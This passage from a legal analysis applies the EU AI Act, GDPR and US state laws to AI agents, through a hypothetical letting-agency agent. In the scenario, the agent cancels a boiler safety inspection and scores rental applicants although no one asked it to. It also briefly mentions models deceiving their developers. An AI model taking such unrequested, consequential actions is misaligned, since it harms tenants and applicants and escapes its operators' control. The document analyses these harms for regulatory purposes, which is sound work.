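The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement about them.

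The person profiled may be someone other than the person the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a system compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns, which could meet the third condition. But it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so the exception does not apply.

This rules out the exception for almost any rental score, because predicting whether someone will pay the rent means evaluating their economic situation or reliability. An agent that only checks whether each applicant has attached three payslips doesn't evaluate anyone, so it could still qualify for the exception.

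According to the European Commission, human involvement cannot change a system's risk class either, because it cannot change what the system is for. It matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. The system is still high-risk even if an employee at the letting agency approves every score before the agent sends a rejection.

### Why intended purpose fits general agents badly

Both routes depend on the intended purpose that the provider sets in its documents and sales material. That works well for a program that does one job. A general agent can read CVs, mark essays and assess borrowers, which are all close to uses in Annex III, but its provider may advertise it only as help with office work.

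Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an agent can be high-risk even if its provider never specified a high-risk use. If the provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

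A provider of a general agent would therefore have to either meet the high-risk requirements or publish real limits on what the agent is for. Most will presumably publish limits. But the Commission's test depends mainly on how the provider presents the agent, so a provider could pass it with carefully worded documents and sell an agent that can still score people.

The draft may also go further than the Act allows. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose. The Commission repeats this distinction but then uses foreseeability to broaden the intended purpose. A court might reject this reading, although a provider that advertises its agent for every kind of work would have weak grounds to object to it.

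The draft doesn't solve the harder problem of timing. The provider classifies the system before selling it, but an agent chooses many of its tasks afterwards. The Commission accepts that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose does not include a listed use. An agent sold only for diaries and repairs therefore keeps its classification even if it later starts scoring applicants.

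### Agents that work together

A company could try to avoid the high-risk tier by dividing the work among several agents. One might collect payslips, a second compare income with rent, and a third write to the applicants, so that each could pass for a minor procedural tool. The European Commission would assess them together. Paragraph 75 of the draft treats AI systems that jointly influence a decision about an individual as a single system, including agents whose linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. Procedural functions can still use the exception if they are genuinely separable and do not feed into the examination of an individual case.

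Paragraph 90 is worded more broadly. It excludes a component of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems" from the exception, without repeating the condition that the agents together serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, it could deny the exception to a harmless translation tool just because the tool works alongside other agents. The Commission probably did not intend this, since paragraph 90 refers back to the earlier passage, but the final version should make that clear.

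The rule on linked agents appears only in the draft guidelines, not in Article 6. In July 2026, the European Union included "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, but it did not add a rule on linked agents. It is unclear who would be the provider of the combined system if the three agents came from three companies. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how companies in the chain share responsibilities under Article 25.

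### A separate track for large models

The four tiers apply to AI systems. General-purpose models, such as the US firm's, have separate rules based on the model's capabilities, as the European Parliament explains. Since August 2025, the provider of any such model has had to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

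Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. These are the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause harm across the EU market. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold. The July 2026 amendments did not change the threshold.

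A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold.

Training compute is fairly easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. It does not affect the risk class of an agent built on the model. The Irish firm's agent does not become high-risk just because the US firm's model has systemic risk, and an agent that scores borrowers is high-risk even if it runs on a small model.

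### When the high-risk rules start

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The European Union attributed the change mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates do not depend on when the standards appear, so Legal 500 advises companies not to plan for another extension.

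The Act treats systems already on the market more leniently. If a provider launches a high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act applies to that system only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Recital 39 of the amending regulation explains that if the first unit of a "type and model" is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the provider can go on selling others of the same design.

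This language suits lifts better than hosted software, which has no individual units. The Irish firm launches its agent in January 2027, well before the Annex III rules take effect. It could apparently sign up new customers in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the agent's design stayed the same.

The law is much less clear about what happens if the firm replaces the underlying model. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. But that test depends on whether the provider foresaw the change in its first conformity assessment, and an agent launched in January 2027 would not have needed one. The rule also gives providers a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even though the software needs regular improvement.

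### Sorting by decision in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act also regulated "high-risk" systems. The statute that replaced it in May 2026 applies instead to automated tools that influence consequential decisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) sets out the definitions. The tool must process personal data and produce an output, such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The decision must significantly affect a person's access to an opportunity, or its terms, in one of seven fields:

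- education
- employment
- residential real estate
- financial and lending services
- insurance
- healthcare
- essential government services or public benefits

The tool must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

The EU uses almost the same phrase in Article 6(3), but a credit score for individuals stays high-risk there however little weight it carries, because producing it involves profiling. Colorado's statute doesn't cover a score that hardly affects the outcome. Its test is broader in one respect, though, because it depends on how a business uses the tool, regardless of what the developer intended.

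Coverage brings lighter duties than it did under the 2024 act. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that Colorado dropped the annual impact assessment and the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, among other things.

The xAI lawsuit may delay enforcement of the law past its start date of 1 January 2027. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the state adopted its detailed rules in November, and xAI then had 28 days to ask a federal court to block the law. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion.

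### Sorting by size in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", regardless of how the models are used. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties are for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar thresholds. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

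California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The model in the calculation above, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would be classed as having systemic risk in the EU but would not be a frontier model in California. Neither state law covers the Irish firm or the Denver agency unless they train a frontier model themselves, no matter how many applicants their agent scores.

### Is the letting agent high-risk when it scores applicants?

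In Lyon, the answer depends partly on what the score measures. The European Commission understands creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, so a score built on income and payment history falls under point 5(b). A score for tidiness or for how well someone would get on with the neighbours probably does not, and no other entry in Annex III covers private letting. If such a score relied on unrelated social behaviour, the ban on social scoring might apply instead. A tool that mainly looks for forged payslips is also outside point 5(b), which exempts systems used to detect financial fraud.

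The other question in the Lyon case is how the Irish firm presents its agent. The table is based on the assumptions that the score is a credit score and that the agent is not protected as a system already on the market.

| How the Irish firm presents the agent | Lyon, from 2 December 2027 | Denver, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| For scoring applicants | High-risk | Covered |
| For all letting work, with no consistent limits | High-risk under the draft guidelines | Covered |
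| For all letting work, promoting applicant screening but excluding it in the terms | High-risk under the draft guidelines | Covered |
| For diaries and repairs only, in all its materials | Not high-risk unless a company changes the purpose | Covered |

The answer for Denver is the same in every row because Colorado's classification depends on the decision. The statute covers leases of residential real estate in Colorado, and the agent rejected the applicant because of the score, so it doesn't matter whether the score measured income or tidiness. The applicant doesn't have to live in Colorado, since the statute protects anyone whose access to an opportunity there is evaluated by a company doing business in the state. The agency could argue that it never "used" a score it had not asked for, but that argument weakens once the agency learns of the rejection and lets it stand.

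On the night in March 2027, the Denver agency would already have duties under the statute, even if the attorney general could not yet enforce them. The Lyon agency would have no duties under the high-risk rules, which start nine months later. Even then, those rules would not apply to the Irish firm's agent unless its design changed significantly, because the firm had launched it in January, before they took effect.

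## Disclosure, logs and incident reports

Some duties to share information apply even to systems that are not high-risk, and a few are already in force. They differ mainly in who receives the information: the person dealing with the agent, the business that subscribes to it, a public authority, or a victim looking for evidence.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, a provider must design any AI system meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission says this duty starts on 2 August 2026. A provider need not give notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and a separate exception covers law enforcement.

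The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how these obligations apply to agents. The Commission approved the guidelines in July, and they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). Like the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, they are not binding.

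An agent that makes bookings, handles letters or negotiates contracts is covered if it can come into contact with people. Its builder often cannot know in advance whether a message will reach a person or another program. In that case, the guidelines call for the agent to identify itself whenever a person is reasonably likely to receive the message. Conventus Law, writing about the draft, called this a shift from requiring disclosure when interaction with a person is certain to requiring it when interaction is plausible. Traffic between machines is exempt if the output is not intended to reach a person.

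Suppose the agent in Lyon cancelled the boiler inspection by e-mailing the gas engineer. The e-mail should have carried a notice, such as a label at the top. If the agent instead cancelled through a booking system, and no person was likely to read the message, the agent did not have to identify itself. The tenant would have received no notice either way, because the agent never contacted them.

According to the European Commission, one prominent notice before the first contact is usually enough, but the agent must also disclose what it is if someone asks. The following are not enough on their own:

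- a clause in the terms and conditions
- a watermark or metadata that people cannot see
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs"

The Commission reads the exception for obvious cases narrowly. It could apply to trained staff at the letting agency who use the agent every day, but probably not to an engineer who receives an ordinary-looking e-mail.

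Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, The Brussels Times reports. The Irish firm launches in January 2027, so it must comply from the first day. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The high-risk rules add another notice duty in Article 26(11). From December 2027, a business that uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. That would include a rental applicant in Lyon with a credit score.

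### Who is the deployer of an agent's output?

The AI Act doesn't define the "authority" that makes a company a deployer. Under the guidelines, a company has authority if it takes responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it uses the system, including the outputs. It doesn't need technical control, which supports treating the Lyon agency as a deployer.

The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that an employee who sets up the agent is not a separate deployer, and that the agency remains the deployer if a contractor operates the agent on its behalf. The landlord who owns the flat is probably not a deployer either. The guidelines give the similar example of a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the advertising agency decide whether and how to use AI.

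The definition of deployer fits less well when the agent does something unasked. If the Lyon agency subscribed for help with diaries and repairs, it could argue that it had no authority over the score because it never decided to use the agent to score applicants. It is probably still the deployer, since Article 3 ties that role to the use of a system, not to each output.

This matters less under Article 50 than one might expect, because the provider has the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Deployers must give notice only about emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deep fakes and some published text on matters of public interest. The Lyon agency might have to label an AI-generated photograph that makes a flat look better than it is, since the guidelines treat flattering product images as deep fakes. But the agency probably would not breach Article 50(1) by removing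 the AI label from the agent's e-mails.

### Does a label help anyone find out who is responsible?

The European Commission wants agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. It cites both the delegation of authority and accountability for the consequences as reasons. Jones Walker considers this more an accountability rule than a transparency rule, because someone negotiating with software mainly needs to know who will be bound by the result.

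In the boiler case, a label saying that an AI agent was cancelling the safety check for a named letting agency could have led the engineer to phone the agency and ask whether it meant to cancel. Even without that call, the message would have given the tenant the agency's name as a starting point.

The objection is that a label does not identify anyone who will pay. Jones Walker writes that a label shows how content was made, but not whether it is true, who stands behind it or what to do if it is wrong. Adding the principal's name solves only part of this problem. The e-mail would name the letting agency, but the engineer might still not know about the Irish firm, which let the AI agent cancel appointments without asking anyone. A company also does not become liable just because an agent names it. And Article 50(1) itself requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, so a court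 might not enforce the Commission's addition.

Labels also depend on companies being honest, and the people most likely to commit fraud are the least likely to disclose anything. Jones Walker points to research on misinformation warnings in which people trusted false content more when only some of it carried a warning. It is uncertain whether AI labels have the same effect. Labels still seem worth having because they let people question an action before it does damage, but they are a poor substitute for evidence afterwards.

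### What the business customer learns

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must cover, among other things:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known limitations
- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- measures for human oversight
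- maintenance, including software updates
- how to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant

An agency with such instructions could hardly claim that it had no idea what the agent might do. But Article 13 takes effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest, and applies only to high-risk systems. In March 2027, the AI Act therefore does not require the Irish firm to give the Lyon agency these instructions, and the agency has to rely on its contract.

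Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, although the provider may protect its trade secrets. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

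The US firm may have to tell the Irish firm that its model sometimes takes actions nobody requested, but the Act does not require the Irish firm to pass the warning on. Colorado's statute will require the Irish firm to notify its Denver customer of material updates, but only those that concern the system's role in decisions about people. The firm would not have to give notice of a change that made the agent more willing to cancel appointments.

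Where no law requires disclosure, companies choose what to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with the developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model.

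These figures measure only what companies publish, and some may have tested their agents thoroughly without publishing the results. The sample consists of well-known products, and a small builder like the Irish firm may well publish less. A safety report on the model alone is of limited use to a customer, because it is unlikely to show what happens when a builder connects that model to a calendar full of safety inspections.

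### Logs and who must keep them

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications and help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show, for example, when each use began and ended and who verified the result. The Act does not specify whether the log for an agent that scores borrowers must include every tool the agent used, the text it sent to the model, or the model's reply.

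Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. With a hosted agent, the builder usually controls most of the logs, and the customer may control only what it can download. The supplier of the model is neither provider nor deployer of the agent, so these articles do not require it to keep its own record of the exchanges.

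Six months is a short time to keep logs compared with the ten years for which a provider must keep its technical documentation. People start asking questions immediately after a gas leak, but a rejected applicant may take much longer to suspect a pattern. By then, the company may have lawfully deleted the log entries.

Authorities can see much more than customers. A provider of a high-risk system must give them the logs it controls if they make a reasoned request. They can also obtain the documentation and training data, and the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed. If an authority cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

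Since the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office has also supervised most agents built by the company that supplies their model. It can order a company to keep all the data the Office needs for its assessment. The Irish firm uses another company's model, so its agent remains under national supervision.

### Reporting serious incidents

A "serious incident" under the AI Act is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The carbon monoxide poisoning probably qualifies, even though the agent caused it only indirectly. The deleted photographs and the shop's lost income probably do not. The applicant's rejection might qualify if the score was discriminatory.

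Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that does not yet know everything can send an incomplete report first.

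The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule is especially useful for hosted services, where the provider could otherwise repair the fault overnight, and nobody could then reproduce it.

Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it has no practical effect until the classification rules for high-risk systems start. If the agent is never high-risk, Article 73 will never cover it. Article 55 is already in force and applies to companies much further from the boiler. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. If the US firm's model is in that group, the firm may have to report the poisoning in March 2027. But the firm sees only the text passing through its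 model, so it might never learn that the boiler leaked.

American states have also focused on the companies that develop models. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting than California's.

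| Rule | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure | No practical effect until December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In application since August 2025 |
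| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In application since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Not yet in application; starts on 1 January 2027 |

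Neither state law clearly covers the poisoning in Denver. If the US firm develops a frontier model, someone might argue that the agent's unrequested cancellation was a loss of control that caused bodily injury. But the agent used a calendar it had permission to change, and legislators were thinking of much larger disasters. SB 53 also exempts the reports from California's public records law, so a victim could not use that law to get a copy from the state.

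State laws on chatbot disclosure are narrower than Article 50. California's 2019 bot law prohibits hiding a bot's artificial identity to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote. The state's newer companion chatbot law excludes bots used only for customer service or business operations. Maine requires notice when a chatbot used in trade could mislead a consumer into thinking it is human. Utah generally requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. An AI agent's email to a gas engineer about a cancelled appointment would probably fall outside all four laws.

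### The log of the cancelled inspection

Several companies probably hold part of the record:

- The Irish firm has the fullest log, with the agent's instructions, the tools it used and the results.
- The US firm may have the requests to its model and the replies, if it stores them.
- The cloud host has the disks, but may be unable to read what is on them.
- The Lyon agency has its calendar, its sent e-mails and whatever activity log the Irish firm shows it.
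- The gas engineer has the cancellation.

None of them has to keep a log under Articles 12, 19 or 26 in March 2027. Those rules do not yet apply, and they would not cover an agent sold for diaries and repairs anyway. The Irish firm probably keeps logs to fix faults and send bills, but it can choose how long to store them, within the limits of its contracts and data protection law. If it normally deletes them after 30 days, the best evidence about the boiler could be gone by the end of April.

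Even if the log survives, the AI Act gives the tenant no right to see it. The tenant can complain to the market surveillance authority, but the authority must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Under the GDPR, the tenant can ask the agency for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which the agency must normally provide within a month. This could include a log entry that names the tenant. It might not include the builder's instructions or the record of similar failures at other agencies, which would be more useful for proving a defect or carelessness. The tenant would need a court to order disclosure of those, as the Product Liability Directive allows in claims over defective products.

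## Human oversight when no one is watching

Human oversight is meant to let a person stop a harmful act or undo it in time, whereas a log can only help show afterwards why the boiler inspection disappeared. The term covers several arrangements, and a company's choice among them matters a great deal when its agent works overnight.

### Approval, supervision and review

- Approval of each act means that the agent proposes an action and nothing happens until a person agrees.
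- Supervision with power to intervene means that a person can follow the work as it happens, and the agent carries on unless that person stops it.
- Review afterwards means that a person examines an action that has already taken effect, and corrects or reverses it if that is still possible.

These forms of oversight differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the Lyon agency's employee is asleep, an agent that needs approval leaves the inspection in the diary, while an agent under supervision cancels it. Under review, the cancellation stands until somebody notices it, possibly after the boiler has leaked.

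A builder can require approval for a few kinds of act, such as deleting files or cancelling safety checks, and let the agent do the rest alone. A business that had to approve everything would gain little from buying an agent. Reviewing acts afterwards may be enough when they are easy to reverse. If an employee had reviewed the night's activity at eight in the morning, the agency could have rebooked the gas engineer and perhaps saved the shop's supply contract.

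### What Article 14 asks of the provider

Article 14 of the AI Act is one of the rules for high-risk systems, so from December 2027 it could apply to credit scoring of rental applicants, but probably not to the agent's work on boilers. The official text has five paragraphs (European Commission, *Article 14*).

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Those listed risks do not include a shop's lost income. Paragraph 3 requires the measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

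Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
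- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Paragraph 5 comes closest to requiring human approval of each act. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to police, migration and border work if double checking is disproportionate under the law.

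The provider of an agent that scores applicants overnight could probably comply by making it hold every rejection until an employee arrives. Paragraph 1 is about design, and paragraph 3 lets the oversight measures vary. On a strict reading, though, paragraph 1 requires that somebody be able to oversee the agent whenever it is in use, including overnight.

The stop button is harder to design for an agent than for a factory machine. If an employee halts the agent after it has cancelled one gas engineer but before it has booked another, the flat is left with no engineer booked. The builder has to plan for the fact that the agent might have to complete or reverse its current task to reach a safe state. If the agent has passed part of the job to another company's agent, the button may not stop that one.

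It is also unclear how anyone would prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has set clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline*, but one national authority cannot settle what "effective" means for the whole EU.

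### What Article 26 leaves to the customer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer is free to organise its own staff for this. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

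For a hosted high-risk system, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Task | Remote provider | Business customer |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | Builds in a way to stop it safely | Decides which employees may stop it, and when they should |
| Understanding its limits | Explains them in the instructions | Trains its staff and follows the instructions |
| Watching it work | Makes the activity visible and collects reports from customers | Monitors its own use |
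| Responding to danger | Investigates and corrects the system | Suspends use and reports |

The customer's part in oversight depends heavily on the provider's. If the Irish firm's activity log shows only "diary updated, 14 changes", even a well-trained employee cannot tell that one of the changes removed a safety inspection. The agency can still disconnect the agent from its accounts, which stops further damage but may leave tasks half done.

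The provider can see things that no single customer can. If agents at six agencies cancel boiler inspections in the same week, the Irish firm may notice a pattern where each agency sees only one odd event. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to pass relevant information from their monitoring back to the provider. But it does not require the provider to watch every customer's agent live, so the agency cannot assume that anyone at the firm is watching.

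### Decisions with no person in them

The GDPR does not depend on the AI Act's risk classes or dates, so it protects the rental applicant in Lyon in March 2027. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still take such a decision if:

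- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Yazgan (2026) argues in *The GDPR and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act* that ambiguities in Article 22 limit its effectiveness. The word "solely" is probably one of them, because a company might try to escape the article by having a clerk approve whatever the system decides. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities reject this and require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

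In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole further in *SCHUFA*. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely someone was to repay a loan, and a bank then refused to lend to that person. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the credit agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the refusal to the bank, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

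In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

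### The rejected applicant in Lyon

The agent's rejection looks like a breach of Article 22. No person took part in the decision, and being refused a flat probably affects someone about as seriously as being refused a loan. The applicant had not consented, and no law authorised the decision. The agency could claim that automation was necessary for the contract, but an employee could have read the application in the morning. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the GDPR so that the contract exception could apply even when a person could have made the decision.

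If the agent only produces the score and an employee sends the rejection, the answer depends on how much the employee relies on the score. If they reject everyone below 600 points without opening the files, *SCHUFA* suggests that the score itself counts as the decision.

The ruling is harder to apply to a hosted agent when deciding who is responsible. SCHUFA calculated scores as its own business, whereas the Irish firm would usually be a processor, which handles personal data on a customer's instructions, so the agency would be responsible for the decision. But neither company had asked the agent to score anyone, so a data protection authority might have to work out which of them, if either, had determined the score's purpose.

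The explanation could also be difficult, because nobody may know why a language model gave the applicant 540 points and not 620. The agency could use the Court's comparison method, rerunning the same application with a higher income to see whether the rejection disappears. That works only if the Irish firm can still supply the same model and instructions and the model gives roughly the same answer each time.

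The applicant can complain to the data protection authority and may also have a claim for compensation.

### Human review in Colorado and California

Colorado does not restrict automated decisions the way Article 22 does. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an official summary of the new statute, a business must explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision. The consumer can then correct wrong personal data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

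The business has to provide the review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. Under rules the state adopted in November, it must consider the potential harm to the consumer, the cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A business that refuses must justify its decision with specific evidence. That would be hard for the Denver agency, since an employee can reread a rental application in a few minutes.

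National Law Review's *The Statute Was the Threat. The Rule is the Invoice* (2026) explains that the August draft of the rules required the reviewer to be independent, trained and able to reverse the decision, and to work without help from the AI. The October draft confirmed that a business keeps its duties if a third party runs the tool for it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The Denver agency therefore could not send the applicant to the Irish firm. A host that supplies only servers is further removed from these duties, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded web hosting and data storage from the statute's definition of the technology.

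*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the number of exempt industries. Review may also come too late, because the agency may have let the flat to someone else by the time an employee reconsiders the application. The right to reconsideration does not give the applicant another flat.

California's privacy regulations include rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making (DLA Piper, 2026), whereas Colorado's statute also covers a score that influences a human decision. A California business generally has to let consumers opt out of automated decisions on matters such as housing and lending, but need not if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

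A business can also stay outside these California rules by involving a person from the start. That person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

| Rule | Scope | Human involvement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; usually on request afterwards if one does | In application since 2018 |
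| Colorado statute | Decisions that the technology materially influences | On request after an adverse decision, if commercially reasonable | Not yet in application; starts on 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| California privacy regulations | Decisions in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Opt-out, or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision | Rules on automated decisions not yet in application; start on 1 January 2027 |

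### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

All these rules assume that a person reviewing a machine's output has a decent chance of noticing errors, but early research gave reasons to doubt this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 aviation study in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. In 2020, researchers found that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) concludes from work on algorithm-assisted decisions that human oversight often becomes procedural.

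Newer experiments are more encouraging, though not uniformly so. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people working with an AI assistant to people working alone as they checked whether a court may rule against a defendant who never responded. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement. Reviewers who used it relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. On most requirements, they were more accurate than the assistant alone.

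*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 hard items on which the AI had low confidence. The AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI got right (p = 0.006), but the 5.3-point gain on the items it got wrong was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). The paper treats this as a sign of overreliance. The figures also fit a milder reading, in which the help did not make people less accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave them little benefit on the items where a human check was most needed.

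What reviewers see also affects their accuracy. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of presenting an AI's work on statements the AI was unsure about. Showing the AI's verdict helped most when the verdict was right and hurt most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not rise. Showing only search results and the evidence the AI had gathered raised accuracy to 79.3% on statements the AI had judged correctly, without lowering it on the others. This may be because the AI sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from sound evidence.

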